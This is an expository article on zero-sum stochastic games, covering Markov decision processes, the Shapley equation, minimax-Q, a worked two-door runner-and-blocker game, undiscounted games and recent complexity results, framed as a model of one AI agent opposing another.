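# Zero-sum stochastic games as a model of one AI agent trying to thwart another

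## What a stochastic game is and what "zero-sum" adds

A zero-sum stochastic game is a mathematical model of two agents who act repeatedly in a shared situation that changes with their actions. Their interests are exactly opposed, so whatever one gains, the other loses. Chess and Go fit this description, as does an AI agent whose whole task is to make another AI agent fail at its own. The model comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes also depend on what others decide. In the 1990s, researchers began using it in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error. The model is easiest to explain by starting with a single agent.

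### One agent in a changing situation

The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) uses the example of a Mars rover that has collected its samples and must return to base. It can drive straight down a steep slope, which half the time gets it home, for a reward of 10, and half the time breaks it, for a reward of −10. Or it can take a detour past two sites. Reaching each site gives a reward of −1, but the rover may get stuck for good on the way, for a reward of −3. The chance of getting stuck is 0.1 on the drive to the first site and 0.2 on the drive from there to the second. From the second site, the rover always gets home and receives the reward of 10.

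This is a Markov decision process, the standard model of one agent making a series of decisions. The *state* is a full description of the situation at one turn (here, where the rover is and whether it still works). In each state the agent chooses an *action*. The *dynamics*, or transition function, give the probability of each next state from the current state and action. The *reward* is the number the agent receives for the step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random, such as "left with probability 0.3".

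The word "Markov" means that the state must contain everything that affects what can happen next, so once you know the state and the action, knowing the past doesn't improve your predictions. This condition is demanding, but a modeller can often meet it by adding information to the state. For instance, if the rover's mission stops after a hundred turns, the state has to include the turn number.

The *discount factor*, written γ, determines how rewards at different times add up. It is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward is multiplied by it once for each turn of delay, so the agent tries to maximise the average, over all the chance events, of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. γ can represent either the agent's impatience or a probability of 1 − γ that the whole process stops after each turn, and the two readings are mathematically equivalent. Under the second reading, γ = 0.95 means the rover's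 battery has a one-in-twenty chance of dying at each step. When γ is below 1, the total stays finite even if play could go on forever. With γ = 0.9 and no reward above 1, for example, it cannot exceed 10. Changing γ changes the problem, and Albrecht and colleagues stress that it is part of the agent's objective, not a setting for an engineer to tune.

We can solve the rover's problem by working backwards. With γ = 0.95, being at the second site is worth 10. Being at the first is worth 0.8 × (−1 + 0.95 × 10) + 0.2 × (−3) = 6.2. Taking the detour from the start is therefore worth 0.9 × (−1 + 0.95 × 6.2) + 0.1 × (−3), or about 4.1, while the slope is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, so the rover should take the detour. Every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has a best policy that needs no randomness, depends only on the current state, and does at least as well as any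 other policy from every state.

### A second agent

That result can fail once somebody else is acting too. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, pointed out that a Markov decision process can represent other agents only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. Suppose a saboteur can roll rocks onto one of the rover's two routes. If the saboteur follows a fixed rule, such as blocking the detour one day in three, you can include that rule in the dynamics and solve the problem as before. If the saboteur watches the rover and adapts, the chance that each route is blocked changes whenever the rover changes its policy, so the problem no longer has fixed dynamics.

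A *stochastic game* (or Markov game) handles this by treating both agents as decision-makers. For two players it is a tuple, that is, an ordered list of ingredients:

G = (S, A₁, A₂, T, R₁, R₂, μ, γ)

S is the set of states. A₁ and A₂ are the sets of actions available to players 1 and 2. T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) is the probability that state s′ comes next if the players choose a₁ and a₂ in state s. R₁(s, a₁, a₂) and R₂(s, a₁, a₂) are the players' rewards for that turn, μ gives the probability of each starting state, and γ is the discount factor. The definition differs only slightly from the single-agent model, in that the dynamics and rewards now depend on both players' actions.

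*A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2019) gives the order of play. Both players see the current state, then each picks an action without knowing the other's. Both then see the two actions, from which they can work out the reward, and the dynamics produce the next state. Games with alternating turns, like chess, also fit, because the waiting player has nothing to choose that turn. A policy may depend on everything that has happened so far, but the theory mostly deals with *stationary* policies, which depend only on the current state.

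*An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Veloso, 2000) describes the stochastic game as a merger of the Markov decision process and the matrix game. A matrix game lasts one turn, and a table gives the payoffs for each pair of actions. Each state of a stochastic game has such a table. The players choose actions, collect their rewards, and move to another state with another table. This is harder than a string of separate games because a player may want to accept a poor reward now to reach a state with a better table.

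### Good policies when the other player matters

Bowling and Veloso use matching pennies to show that no policy is best against every opponent. Two players each show heads or tails. If the coins match, player 1 takes a dollar from player 2, and otherwise player 1 pays player 2 a dollar. Player 1 should therefore show heads against an opponent who shows heads, and tails against one who shows tails. Each opponent policy does have a *best response*, which is a policy that earns as much as possible against it.

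A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability. To check whether a pair of stationary policies is an equilibrium, we can fix player 2's policy and treat it as part of the dynamics, as with the rule-following saboteur. This leaves player 1 with a Markov decision process. We then solve it to see whether player 1 could do better, and repeat the check with the roles swapped. The pair is an equilibrium if neither player can do better.

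A game can have more than one equilibrium. In one of Albrecht and colleagues' examples, two players each choose A or B, and both get 10 if they choose the same letter and nothing otherwise. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses by tossing a coin, and they get 5 each on average. A player can therefore know that a game has an equilibrium without knowing which one to aim for, or whether the other player is aiming for the same one.

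### Zero-sum

The definition so far doesn't require any fixed relation between R₁ and R₂, and a game without one is called *general-sum*. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. In Albrecht and colleagues' version, both get −1 if they both cooperate and −3 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −5. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Their interests partly conflict and partly coincide, so the game is called *mixed-motive*.

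A two-player game is *zero-sum* when R₂ = −R₁ in every state and for every pair of actions. The game then needs only one reward function R, whose discounted total one player tries to maximize and the other tries to minimize. It also doesn't matter which equilibrium of a discounted zero-sum game the players aim for, because each player's payoff is the same in all of them. The maximizing player's payoff is called the value of the game.

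In a zero-sum game, no outcome is better for both players than another, so they have nothing to bargain over. Littman acknowledged when he adopted this restriction that it simplifies the mathematics but leaves no way to study cooperation. The condition is also stricter than everyday rivalry. Two drivers racing for the same gap are competing, but both want to avoid a crash, and that shared preference makes their game general-sum.

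### From Shapley to machine learning

Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953). In a 2015 look back at the paper's influence, also titled *Stochastic games*, Solan and Vieille call his model the first general dynamic model of a game. It was zero-sum from the start. Two players move through a finite number of positions. In each position they independently pick a number, and one player pays the other an amount that depends on the position and the two picks. The game then either stops or moves to another position, with probabilities that also depend on the position and the picks.

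Shapley required some chance of stopping at every step, whatever the players did. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* explains, this ensures that play eventually ends and that expected payoffs stay finite. A discount factor of 0.9 is the special case in which the chance of stopping is always 0.1. Later work loosened Shapley's conditions. Fink proved in 1964 that general-sum stochastic games have equilibria too, and *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* (1966), by Hoffman and Karp, dealt with play that never ends.

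Littman came to the same model from a video game, as he recounts in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019). His mentor David Ackley had designed "sumo", and Littman wanted to apply Q-learning to it. Q-learning was then a new method by which a single agent learns what each action in each state is worth. Littman realised that Q-learning could not find a good strategy, because it looks for one best action per state and a good sumo player has to be unpredictable some of the time. He turned to game theory, and his 1994 paper brought the zero-sum model to machine learning, along with a learning algorithm for it, minimax-Q.

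Littman used the name "Markov games" and later wished he had used "stochastic games", the better-known term. He thought of the model as a generalisation of the Markov decision process, then found out that Shapley's results came four years before anyone had defined Markov decision processes. The single-agent Markov decision process is a special case of a zero-sum stochastic game, in which the minimising player has only one choice in every state. Littman left general-sum games out of the paper, expecting to have something to say about them by the next deadline. They turned out to be "really really really subtle", and in the retrospective he doubts whether they have a meaningful solution.

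### The two-door game

Littman tested his algorithm on a two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid. The game has 760 possible positions, counting who has the ball, which is too many to follow by hand. A much smaller game has the same basic conflict between an attacker trying to get past and a defender trying to block the way.

Each turn a runner picks the left or the right door while a blocker guards one of them. Neither sees the other's choice in advance.

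| | Blocker guards left | Blocker guards right |
|---|---|---|
| Runner picks left | They meet and play another turn | Runner gets 1, game ends |
| Runner picks right | Runner gets 1, game ends | Blocker catches the runner, game ends at 0 |

The discount factor is 0.9, so getting through is worth 1 to the runner on the first turn, 0.9 on the second, and 0.81 on the third. The blocker's payoff is minus the runner's. The discount factor can also be read as a one-in-ten chance after each turn that something outside the game ends the chase, with nothing for either side.

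The tuple's state set has one state in which the players make choices, plus the end states. The two doors are equally good for the runner when unguarded and differ only in what happens when the runner meets the blocker there. Under these rules, the blocker can never finish above 0 and the runner can never finish below it, so a zero-sum game need not be even.

### What this description has already assumed

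Some of the assumptions are part of the definition, and others concern what the players know about the game. Game theorists usually assume that every player knows every component of the game, and often also that each knows the others know, and so on. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning usually assume that players know much less. As Albrecht and colleagues describe it, agents in that field do not know the dynamics, the other agents' rewards or even their own reward function, and have to learn about them by playing. Bowling and Veloso similarly divide solution methods into those that need the dynamics and rewards as input and those that work from observations. The description of the two-door game above follows the game theorists' convention. Its full set of assumptions is as follows.

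1. The payoffs are exactly opposed, in every state and for every pair of actions. A blocker who found guarding tiring, or who minded more about one door than the other, would be playing a different game.
2. Both players see the state, and after each turn both see what the other did.
3. Both players know the dynamics. The runner knows that a meeting at the left door means another turn and that a meeting at the right door means capture, and both know that there is no third door.
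4. Both players know the rewards, the other's as well as their own. A player who is sure that the game is zero-sum gets the other's for free, by putting a minus sign in front of its own.
5. Both players can find their best policies. In a game with one live state and two actions each, that takes a little algebra. In Go, nobody could work through the states one by one.

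## What the model guarantees and how the guarantee is computed

Suppose the two-door game lasts only one turn, so that the runner gets nothing if it meets the blocker at either door. The result then depends on who has to announce a door first. If the runner does, the blocker guards that door and the runner gets 0. If the blocker does, the runner takes the other door and gets 1.

That stops being true once the players may randomise. A runner who announces that it will choose its door by tossing a fair coin gets 1/2 on average, whichever door the blocker guards. The blocker can likewise announce that it will toss a fair coin to choose which door to guard, and this limits the runner to an average of 1/2 whatever the runner does.

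### One turn

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that randomising has this effect in every zero-sum game with one turn and finitely many actions. Let M(a₁, a₂) be player 1's payoff for each pair of actions, and let p and q be the probabilities with which the two players choose. His minimax theorem is the equation

max over p of min over q of Σ p(a₁) M(a₁, a₂) q(a₂) = min over q of max over p of Σ p(a₁) M(a₁, a₂) q(a₂)

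The left side is the most that player 1 can guarantee when player 2 knows p and responds as harmfully as possible. The right side is the least that player 2 can hold player 1 to when player 1 knows q. Both sides equal the value of the matrix, written val(M). The opponent may know the probabilities but not which action will be drawn.

Daskalakis and Pan call the theorem the birth of game theory and note its close tie to linear programming, the problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. In the linear program, player 1 chooses probabilities p and a number v to make v as large as possible, while ensuring that playing p earns at least v on average against each of the opponent's actions. The same guarantee then holds against the opponent's mixtures, because the payoff against a mixture is an average of the payoffs against its actions. For rock, paper, scissors, the solution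 is v = 0 and a probability of one third for each action.

Players can also approach the value without solving a linear program. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly chooses the action that would have done best against the other's past actions. The frequencies of their actions converge to an equilibrium, but sometimes very slowly. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the error after t rounds shrinks roughly like 1/√t. Daskalakis and Pan disproved this with a game in which each player chooses one of n actions and player 1 wins 1 if the choices match. If ties between equally good actions are broken unfavorably, the error can shrink as slowly as t to the power −1/n. With ten actions, halving the error then takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

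### Many turns

Shapley's extension to many turns rests on replacing the future with a number. Suppose you already knew what each possible next state was worth to player 1. The current turn would then be an ordinary matrix game, in which each entry is the immediate reward plus the discounted average worth of the next state. The value of the current state is the value of that matrix:

v(s) = val [ R(s, a₁, a₂) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) v(s′) ]

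This is the Shapley equation, and each state has one. The unknown values appear on both sides, but you can solve for them by starting with any guess for v, computing the right-hand side in every state, using the results as the next guess, and repeating.

Repeated updating converges because discounting shrinks errors. If two guesses differ by at most d in any state, the matrices they produce differ by at most γd in any entry, because a guess enters the matrix only after averaging over next states and multiplying by γ. The values of those matrices also differ by at most γd, since a player who keeps the same probabilities while the matrix changes can lose no more than that. One update therefore reduces the largest difference between any two guesses to at most γ times what it was. Since γ is less than 1, the update is a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point, which repeated updating approaches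 from any starting guess.

The speed depends on γ. Cutting the error to a hundredth of its original size takes at most 44 updates when γ = 0.9, at most 459 when γ = 0.99, and about 4,600 when γ = 0.999.

The equation also shows why stationary policies suffice. Let player 1, in each state, use the best probabilities for that state's matrix, with the true values filled in. Whatever player 2 does this turn, the average of the reward plus γ times the value of the next state is at least v(s). Applying the same fact to the next turn, and the turn after that, gives

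average of [ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿv(sₙ) ] ≥ v(s₀)

The last term goes to 0 as n grows, because γⁿ goes to 0 and the values are bounded. So player 1 gets at least v(s₀) in total, even against an opponent that remembers everything and changes its behaviour from turn to turn. The same argument for player 2 shows that player 1 cannot guarantee more. Neither player gains anything from memory, because the state contains everything that matters about the past.

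The best stationary policy may have to be random, as in rock, paper, scissors. But Littman points out that games with alternating turns always have a best policy without randomness, since a player who can see the other's move doesn't have to guess it.

### The two-door game solved

The two-door game has only one live state, so it has a single Shapley equation. Let v be the runner's value at the start of a turn. If the players meet at the left door, they begin another turn, which is worth 0.9v today.

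| | Blocker guards left | Blocker guards right |
|---|---|---|
| Runner picks left | 0.9v | 1 |
| Runner picks right | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the runner picks left with probability p. It gets 0.9vp + (1 − p) on average if the blocker guards left, and p if the blocker guards right. The first amount falls as p rises and the second grows, so the worse of the two is highest where they are equal. That gives p = 1/(2 − 0.9v). The runner's payoff at that point is p itself, so v = p and

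v = 1/(2 − 0.9v)

Rearranging gives 0.9v² − 2v + 1 = 0. One solution is about 1.46, which is impossible because the runner can't get more than 1. The other is v = (10 − √10)/9, or about 0.760. The table is unchanged if we swap the players' choices, so the same calculation applies to the blocker, who also guards left with probability 0.760.

The runner favours the left door because failing there only causes a delay, so the blocker has to favour it too. They meet on the left in about 58% of turns and on the right in about 6%, and the runner gets through in the remaining 37% or so.

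Repeated updating gives the same answer. Starting from a guess of 0, the updates give 0.5, 0.645, 0.705, 0.732, 0.746 and 0.752. Each is the value of a shorter game that stops after one turn, two turns, and so on, with no further payoff to either side. The error here falls by nearly half or more with each update, much faster than the general minimum of 10%.

A runner whose moves the blocker can predict gets 0. If it always goes left, a blocker who always guards left keeps it there forever, and if it always goes right, a blocker who guards right catches it at once. A more complicated rule, such as alternating between left and right, does no better against a blocker who knows the rule, because that blocker can guard the correct side every turn. Tossing a fair coin is safer, but a blocker who always guards right still holds the runner to 0.5.

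### What a maximin policy gives its player

A runner who goes left with probability 0.760 follows a maximin policy, whose worst-case expected payoff is as high as possible. Here the expected payoff is 0.760 against every blocker. A blocker who always guards right lets the runner through 76% of the time and catches it otherwise. A blocker who always guards left delays the runner until it goes right, and discounting for the delay reduces the expected payoff to 0.760. The guarantee applies to the average payoff, so the runner can still be caught in a particular chase.

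The runner doesn't need to know how the blocker chooses. It could even publish its probabilities, as long as it kept each random draw secret. This saves a lot of work, since predicting an opponent who is also trying to predict you can go on indefinitely. But the policy also misses easy gains. Against a blocker who always guards left, the runner could get 1 by going right, while the maximin policy still gets 0.760.

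Because of this guarantee, the players of a zero-sum game don't have to agree on an equilibrium. Any equilibrium policy for player 1 guarantees it at least the value of the game, and any equilibrium policy for player 2 holds player 1 to at most that value. So if the players choose policies from different equilibria, those policies still form an equilibrium with the same payoffs.

This fails in general-sum games. In the earlier game where two players get 10 each for choosing the same letter, both get nothing if one plays its part of the A equilibrium and the other plays its part of the B equilibrium. Each player still has a maximin policy, which is to toss a coin, and it guarantees an expected payoff of 5. But the other player has no incentive to hold it to 5, and if both play safe, they each average 5 when they could have had 10.

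The Shapley equation fails in general-sum games for the same reason. In a zero-sum game, val turns each state's matrix into one number, which we can then use in the matrices of the states that lead there. A general-sum matrix may have several equilibria with different payoffs. The state's value then depends on which equilibrium the players will choose there, and the equation doesn't determine that choice.

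Computing an equilibrium is also harder in general-sum games. A computer can solve one turn of a zero-sum game as a linear program in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, the classic method for one-turn general-sum games with two players, takes exponential time on some games, even with the best first step. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved in 2006 that finding an equilibrium in these games is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, but researchers generally expect that no fast method finds one in every case.

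*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists places where results about single agents fail to carry over to games. For example, theorems show that no "uncoupled" learning rule reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. A rule is uncoupled if a player adjusts its behaviour without using the other player's payoffs. In a zero-sum game, a player can work out those payoffs from its own, because they are its own with the sign reversed.

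### Minimax-Q and grid soccer

Solving the Shapley equation by repeated updates requires knowing the dynamics and the rewards. Littman's minimax-Q learns the values from play instead. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a, o) of what it will earn if it takes action a in state s while the opponent takes action o, and both play optimally afterwards. After each turn, it does the following.

1. It observes the reward r, the opponent's action and the next state s′.
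2. It moves Q(s, a, o) part of the way towards r + γV(s′), where V(s′) is its current estimate of the next state's value.
3. It treats the estimates for state s as a matrix game and solves the game by linear programming. The solution supplies its new probabilities for state s and a new V(s).

Ordinary Q-learning leaves the opponent's action out of its estimates and replaces the third step with choosing the highest estimate, so its policies are predictable.

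Littman tried both algorithms on his soccer game. Each turn, both players choose to move north, south, east or west or stand still, and the computer carries out the moves in random order. Carrying the ball into the goal scores a point and resets the board. A player who tries to enter the other's square fails to move, and the ball goes to the player standing there. Standing where the attacker wants to go is therefore a good defence, and in some positions a clever defender can block any predictable attacker forever.

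He trained four policies for a million steps each. Each algorithm learned once against an opponent who moved at random and once against another learner of its own kind. He then tested the policies against the random player and against a simple policy he wrote by hand. For the third test he froze each policy and trained a "challenger" to beat it, using Q-learning because it works well against a fixed opponent. He gave every step of a test match a one-in-ten chance of ending the game as a draw, to imitate the discount factor. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each policy won.

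| Policy | Against random player | Against hand-built policy | Against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random player | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning, trained against random player | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning, trained against Q-learning | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

The policy in the last row beat the hand-built player more often than any other policy did, but it won no games against an opponent trained to beat it. Littman found that it had, by luck, learned a perfect defence against the hand-built player's habits. Its good record against a few opponents was almost no evidence of how it would do in the worst case.

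The minimax-Q policies did far better but did not reach the guarantee. The game is symmetric, so a true maximin policy would break even, and 37.5% is well short of that. Littman called the better policy beatable "but only barely so", which seems generous, and attributed the shortfall to unfinished training. The true worst case could be even lower, because the challengers had trained for only a million steps.

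Littman also considered it a practical problem that his method solves a linear program at every step of learning, though this was manageable in a game this small.

### What changes without discounting

These results depend heavily on discounting. If γ = 1 in the two-door game, the runner cares only about getting through eventually. The equation becomes v = 1/(2 − v), whose only solution is v = 1, and the formula for p gives a probability of 1 for going left. But a runner who always goes left gets nothing against a blocker who always guards left.

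So the value is 1, and no policy achieves it, though the runner can come as close as it likes. If the runner goes right once in a hundred turns on average, a blocker who stays on the left will eventually miss it, and no blocker can hold the runner's value below 0.99. Littman explains that undiscounted games may lack a best policy because it is often better to put off a risky action indefinitely. The updates also converge more slowly. Starting from 0, the guesses are now 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on, so reaching an error of 0.01 takes 99 updates, and each further halving of the error roughly doubles the total.

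Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, review which guarantees still hold. When one player's only goal is to reach a target, as here, that player always has stationary policies that guarantee a result arbitrarily close to the value, and the opponent has a stationary policy that is exactly optimal. When the payoff is the long-run average reward, even a nearly optimal policy may need unlimited memory.

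The standard example is the Big Match. Each turn, player 2 secretly picks 0 or 1 and player 1 tries to predict the pick, earning 1 if correct and 0 if not. The first time player 1 predicts 1, player 1 receives that turn's payoff on every turn from then on. Player 2 can hold player 1 to an average of 1/2 by tossing a coin each turn.

With discounting, player 1 can guarantee 1/2 per turn by predicting 1 with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is 1/11 when γ = 0.9 and 1/101 when γ = 0.99. As γ approaches 1, that probability approaches 0, but a player who never predicts 1 gets 0 against an opponent who always picks 1. Without discounting, any fixed positive probability also fails, because if the opponent always picks 0, player 1 eventually predicts 1 and freezes the game at 0. David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson showed in 1968 that player 1 can still guarantee as close to 1/2 as it likes by keeping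 a running count of the opponent's past picks and adjusting the probability to the count.

Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in 1981 that every finite zero-sum stochastic game has a value for long-run averages, and that this value is the limit of the discounted values as γ approaches 1. An agent therefore still has a guarantee without discounting, but the simple policies that achieve it in the discounted game may no longer be enough.

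### How hard solving is

With a fixed discount factor such as 0.9, approximating the value is easy if someone can list the states. Each update solves one small linear program per state, and the number of updates grows only with the number of digits of accuracy wanted. For turn-based games, Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, proved that strategy iteration finds exact solutions in strongly polynomial time when γ is constant. This means that the number of arithmetic steps depends on the numbers of states and actions but not on how many digits the rewards and probabilities have.

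Plain updating can become very slow when γ is part of the input and may be extremely close to 1. Writing γ = 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰ takes only about a hundred binary digits, but plain updating might then need around 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Long-run averages lead to the same problem, since one way to compute them is to solve a discounted game with γ close enough to 1, which can mean exponentially close.

Anne Condon showed in the early 1990s that, for turn-based games, the problem of deciding whether a state is worth at least 1/2 to player 1 lies in both NP and coNP. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. Here, the proof of a "yes" is a good policy for player 1. Once that policy is fixed, player 2 faces a single-agent problem, which a computer can solve quickly to confirm that player 2 can't push the payoff below 1/2. The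 proof of a "no" is a good policy for player 2. Problems in both classes are usually not among the hardest in NP, and many turn out to have fast algorithms, but whether a polynomial-time method exists for turn-based games stayed an open question for decades.

Algorithms for these games have run faster in practice than worst-case theory predicts. Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026), in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, help to explain why for games without chance events. They let an adversary choose the game, then add a little random noise to the rewards. Variants of policy iteration, a method that keeps improving a policy wherever it can, then finish in polynomial time on average, because small changes to the rewards eliminate the slow cases. The result does not extend to games with chance events, where others had already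 shown that policy iteration can stay slow despite the noise.

The worst-case bounds for solving these games improved in autumn 2026. One entry in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of manuscripts by an unreleased OpenAI model, covers mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. Mean-payoff games are scored by long-run average reward. OpenAI's preprint of 25 September dealt with mean-payoff games without chance, and a second, dated 5 October, added chance events. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) describes the second algorithm as finding every position whose value is at least 0, using 2 to the power O((log L)²) operations for an input of L bits. This bound is *quasipolynomial*. It is L raised to a power that grows like log L, which is slightly above polynomial and far below exponential.

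Another paper from October, *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026), reaches a similar bound directly from Shapley's idea that solving a discounted game means finding the fixed point of a contraction. The exact solution can be computed from a good enough approximation of that point, so a faster algorithm for finding fixed points of contractions in general also solves turn-based stochastic games faster.

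Lu and colleagues followed in late November with a strongly polynomial algorithm for turn-based games with a fixed number k of chance positions. They begin with discounted games without chance. Their algorithm keeps a policy for each player and computes what each policy guarantees, so the true value lies between the two guarantees. Each round improves the policies and at least halves the largest gap between the guarantees. To handle chance, they replace one chance position with an end state of unknown worth x, solve the simpler game for trial values of x, and find the one x that fits the original position. Removing a chance position this way roughly squares the running time, so a game of size N takes time N to the power O(2ᵏ). This is polynomial for any fixed k, but the exponent grows exponentially with k.

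The general turn-based case has since been settled. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, lists a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the optimal strategy in a zero-sum stochastic game with perfect information, which is the turn-based case with any number of chance positions. Papers from the same month still describe the problem as open. Daniel Andersson and Peter Bro Miltersen showed in 2009 that solving turn-based games for discounted rewards, long-run averages and reaching a target are equivalent up to polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them gives one for the others.

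Linear programming also improved that week. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the older polynomial-time methods may need more arithmetic steps when the input numbers have more digits. OpenAI's new algorithm removes that dependence, including for the linear programs that solve one-turn zero-sum games.

A solver may need to return a policy as well as a value. In a discounted game, finding the policy from the values takes little extra computation, since each player only has to solve the matrix in its current state. The main result of *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (2026) is that when payoffs are long-run averages, knowing every value does not make the optimal policies easier to find.

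Games with simultaneous moves, like the two-door game, are even harder to solve. If all the numbers in a turn-based game's rules are fractions, its values are always fractions too. The two-door game's rules also use only simple fractions, but its value contains √10. A computer can't write such a value out in full, and comparing it with a threshold can require distinguishing expressions that agree to an enormous number of digits.

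Asadi and Chatterjee give the best current bounds for simultaneous moves when the payoff is a long-run average or the chance of reaching a target. Policies near the optimum can require probabilities so small that writing them down takes exponential space, so guessing a policy and checking it was not a workable approach. They proved that approximate values still have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Deciding whether a value lies above or below a threshold, with a small margin for error, is therefore in both NP and coNP, as had been known for the turn-based problem for three decades. Deciding this without the margin is harder. It is at least as hard as deciding whether a short sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications ends in a positive number, which is difficult because repeated multiplication can produce numbers far too long to write out.

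All of these running times are measured against an input that includes every state. Go on a full-size board has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so even a method that takes one step per state is impractical, and an agent has to use a policy learned from a tiny fraction of the positions.

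## When two agents' objectives are really opposed

The Shapley equation and the interchangeable equilibria depend on the condition R₂ = −R₁. Taken literally, this condition compares the two agents' rewards, which have no common unit. A definition of opposed objectives shouldn't depend on the choice of unit, but this one does. Doubling all of the blocker's rewards in the two-door game doesn't change which outcomes it prefers or how it plays, but the payoffs no longer add up to zero.

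### Zero-sum, constant-sum and strictly competitive games

In a *constant-sum* game, the two payoffs add up to the same number in every outcome. Chess is constant-sum if a win scores 1, a draw 1/2 and a loss 0. Subtracting 1/2 from every score makes it zero-sum without changing what either player wants, so many authors use "zero-sum" for both kinds of game. For instance, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) applies the term to a game in which one player's payoff is the probability that a verifier accepts and the other's is 1 minus that probability.

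A *strictly competitive* game is one in which the players never agree that a change is an improvement. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009), in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, define it over mixed strategies, which are the players' probabilities for choosing actions. Whenever both players change their mixed strategies, either both expected payoffs stay the same or one rises and the other falls. This definition uses only each player's own preferences, so units don't matter. They proved that in every finite game of this kind there are fixed numbers λ > 0 and μ such that

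player 2's payoff = −λ × (player 1's payoff) + μ

A strictly competitive game is therefore a zero-sum game with payoffs measured in different units. Robert Aumann had asserted this without proof in a 1987 survey, and other authors had treated strictly competitive games as a wider class. The blog post *zero sum is a misnomer* describes the same fact geometrically. If you plot each outcome with one player's payoff on each axis, the points all lie on a downward-sloping line.

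One of the two proofs is short. Let a be player 1's payoff in each cell of the table and b player 2's loss, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A cell with a = 1 must also have b = 1, since otherwise moving to a cell with b = 1 would hurt player 2 without helping player 1. Likewise, a cell with a = 0 must have b = 0. Suppose a and b differ somewhere, and call the cell where they differ most C. By gradually shifting probability from a cell where a and b are both 0 to one where both are 1, the players can reach a mixture that gives player 1 exactly the same payoff as C. Because the game is strictly competitive, the mixture must also give player 2 the same loss as C. The average difference between b and a over the mixture then equals the difference in C, which is the largest in the table. This is impossible because the mixture puts some weight on a cell where the difference is 0.

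The definition has to cover probabilistic mixtures of outcomes. Suppose two chess players both value a win at 1, a loss at 0 and a draw at 0.6. They rank the three results in opposite orders. But if each has an even chance of winning or losing by playing on, then playing on is worth 0.5 to each, and both gain by agreeing to a draw. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser extended the theorem beyond finite games in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (2024), and warn that opposition over pure outcomes need not carry over to mixtures.

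In a stochastic game, the units also have to stay fixed from state to state. Suppose each unit player 1 loses is worth one unit to player 2 in state X but two in state Y. Player 1 could give up 1 in Y in return for 1.5 in X, and both would come out 0.5 ahead, ignoring discounting.

Payoffs that add up to a constant on every turn can also give the players a common interest if play may end early. Suppose we pay each player of the two-door game an extra 0.1 for every turn the chase lasts. Their payoffs add up to 0.2 on every turn played. But the extra payments are worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 to each player if the chase never ends and only 0.1 if it ends in a capture on the first turn, so both players have an interest in keeping it going.

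### Equal discounting

Even if a game is zero-sum on every turn, both players can gain from a trade across turns when they discount the future differently. Suppose player 1 has a discount factor of 0.9 and player 2, who is less patient, has one of 0.5. If player 1 gives player 2 one unit of payoff now and player 2 gives back 1.5 on the next turn, player 1 gains −1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.35 and player 2 gains 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25. Both gain whenever the amount given back is between 1/0.9 (about 1.11) and 1/0.5 = 2.

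Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, found that such trades typically enlarge the set of payoffs that two players can reach. But equilibrium play doesn't usually support every trade that would benefit both, however patient the players are. In the example, player 2 gets its share first, so player 1 needs a reason to expect repayment.

*Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* (1999) deals with zero-sum games in which one player knows something the other doesn't. If the players have different discount factors, the repeated game is typically no longer zero-sum, and some examples have cooperative equilibria. In the laboratory experiments of *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, pairs with very different discount factors often traded payoffs over time, with the impatient player getting the higher payoffs first. However,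 these were coordination games, so the players already had a reason to cooperate.

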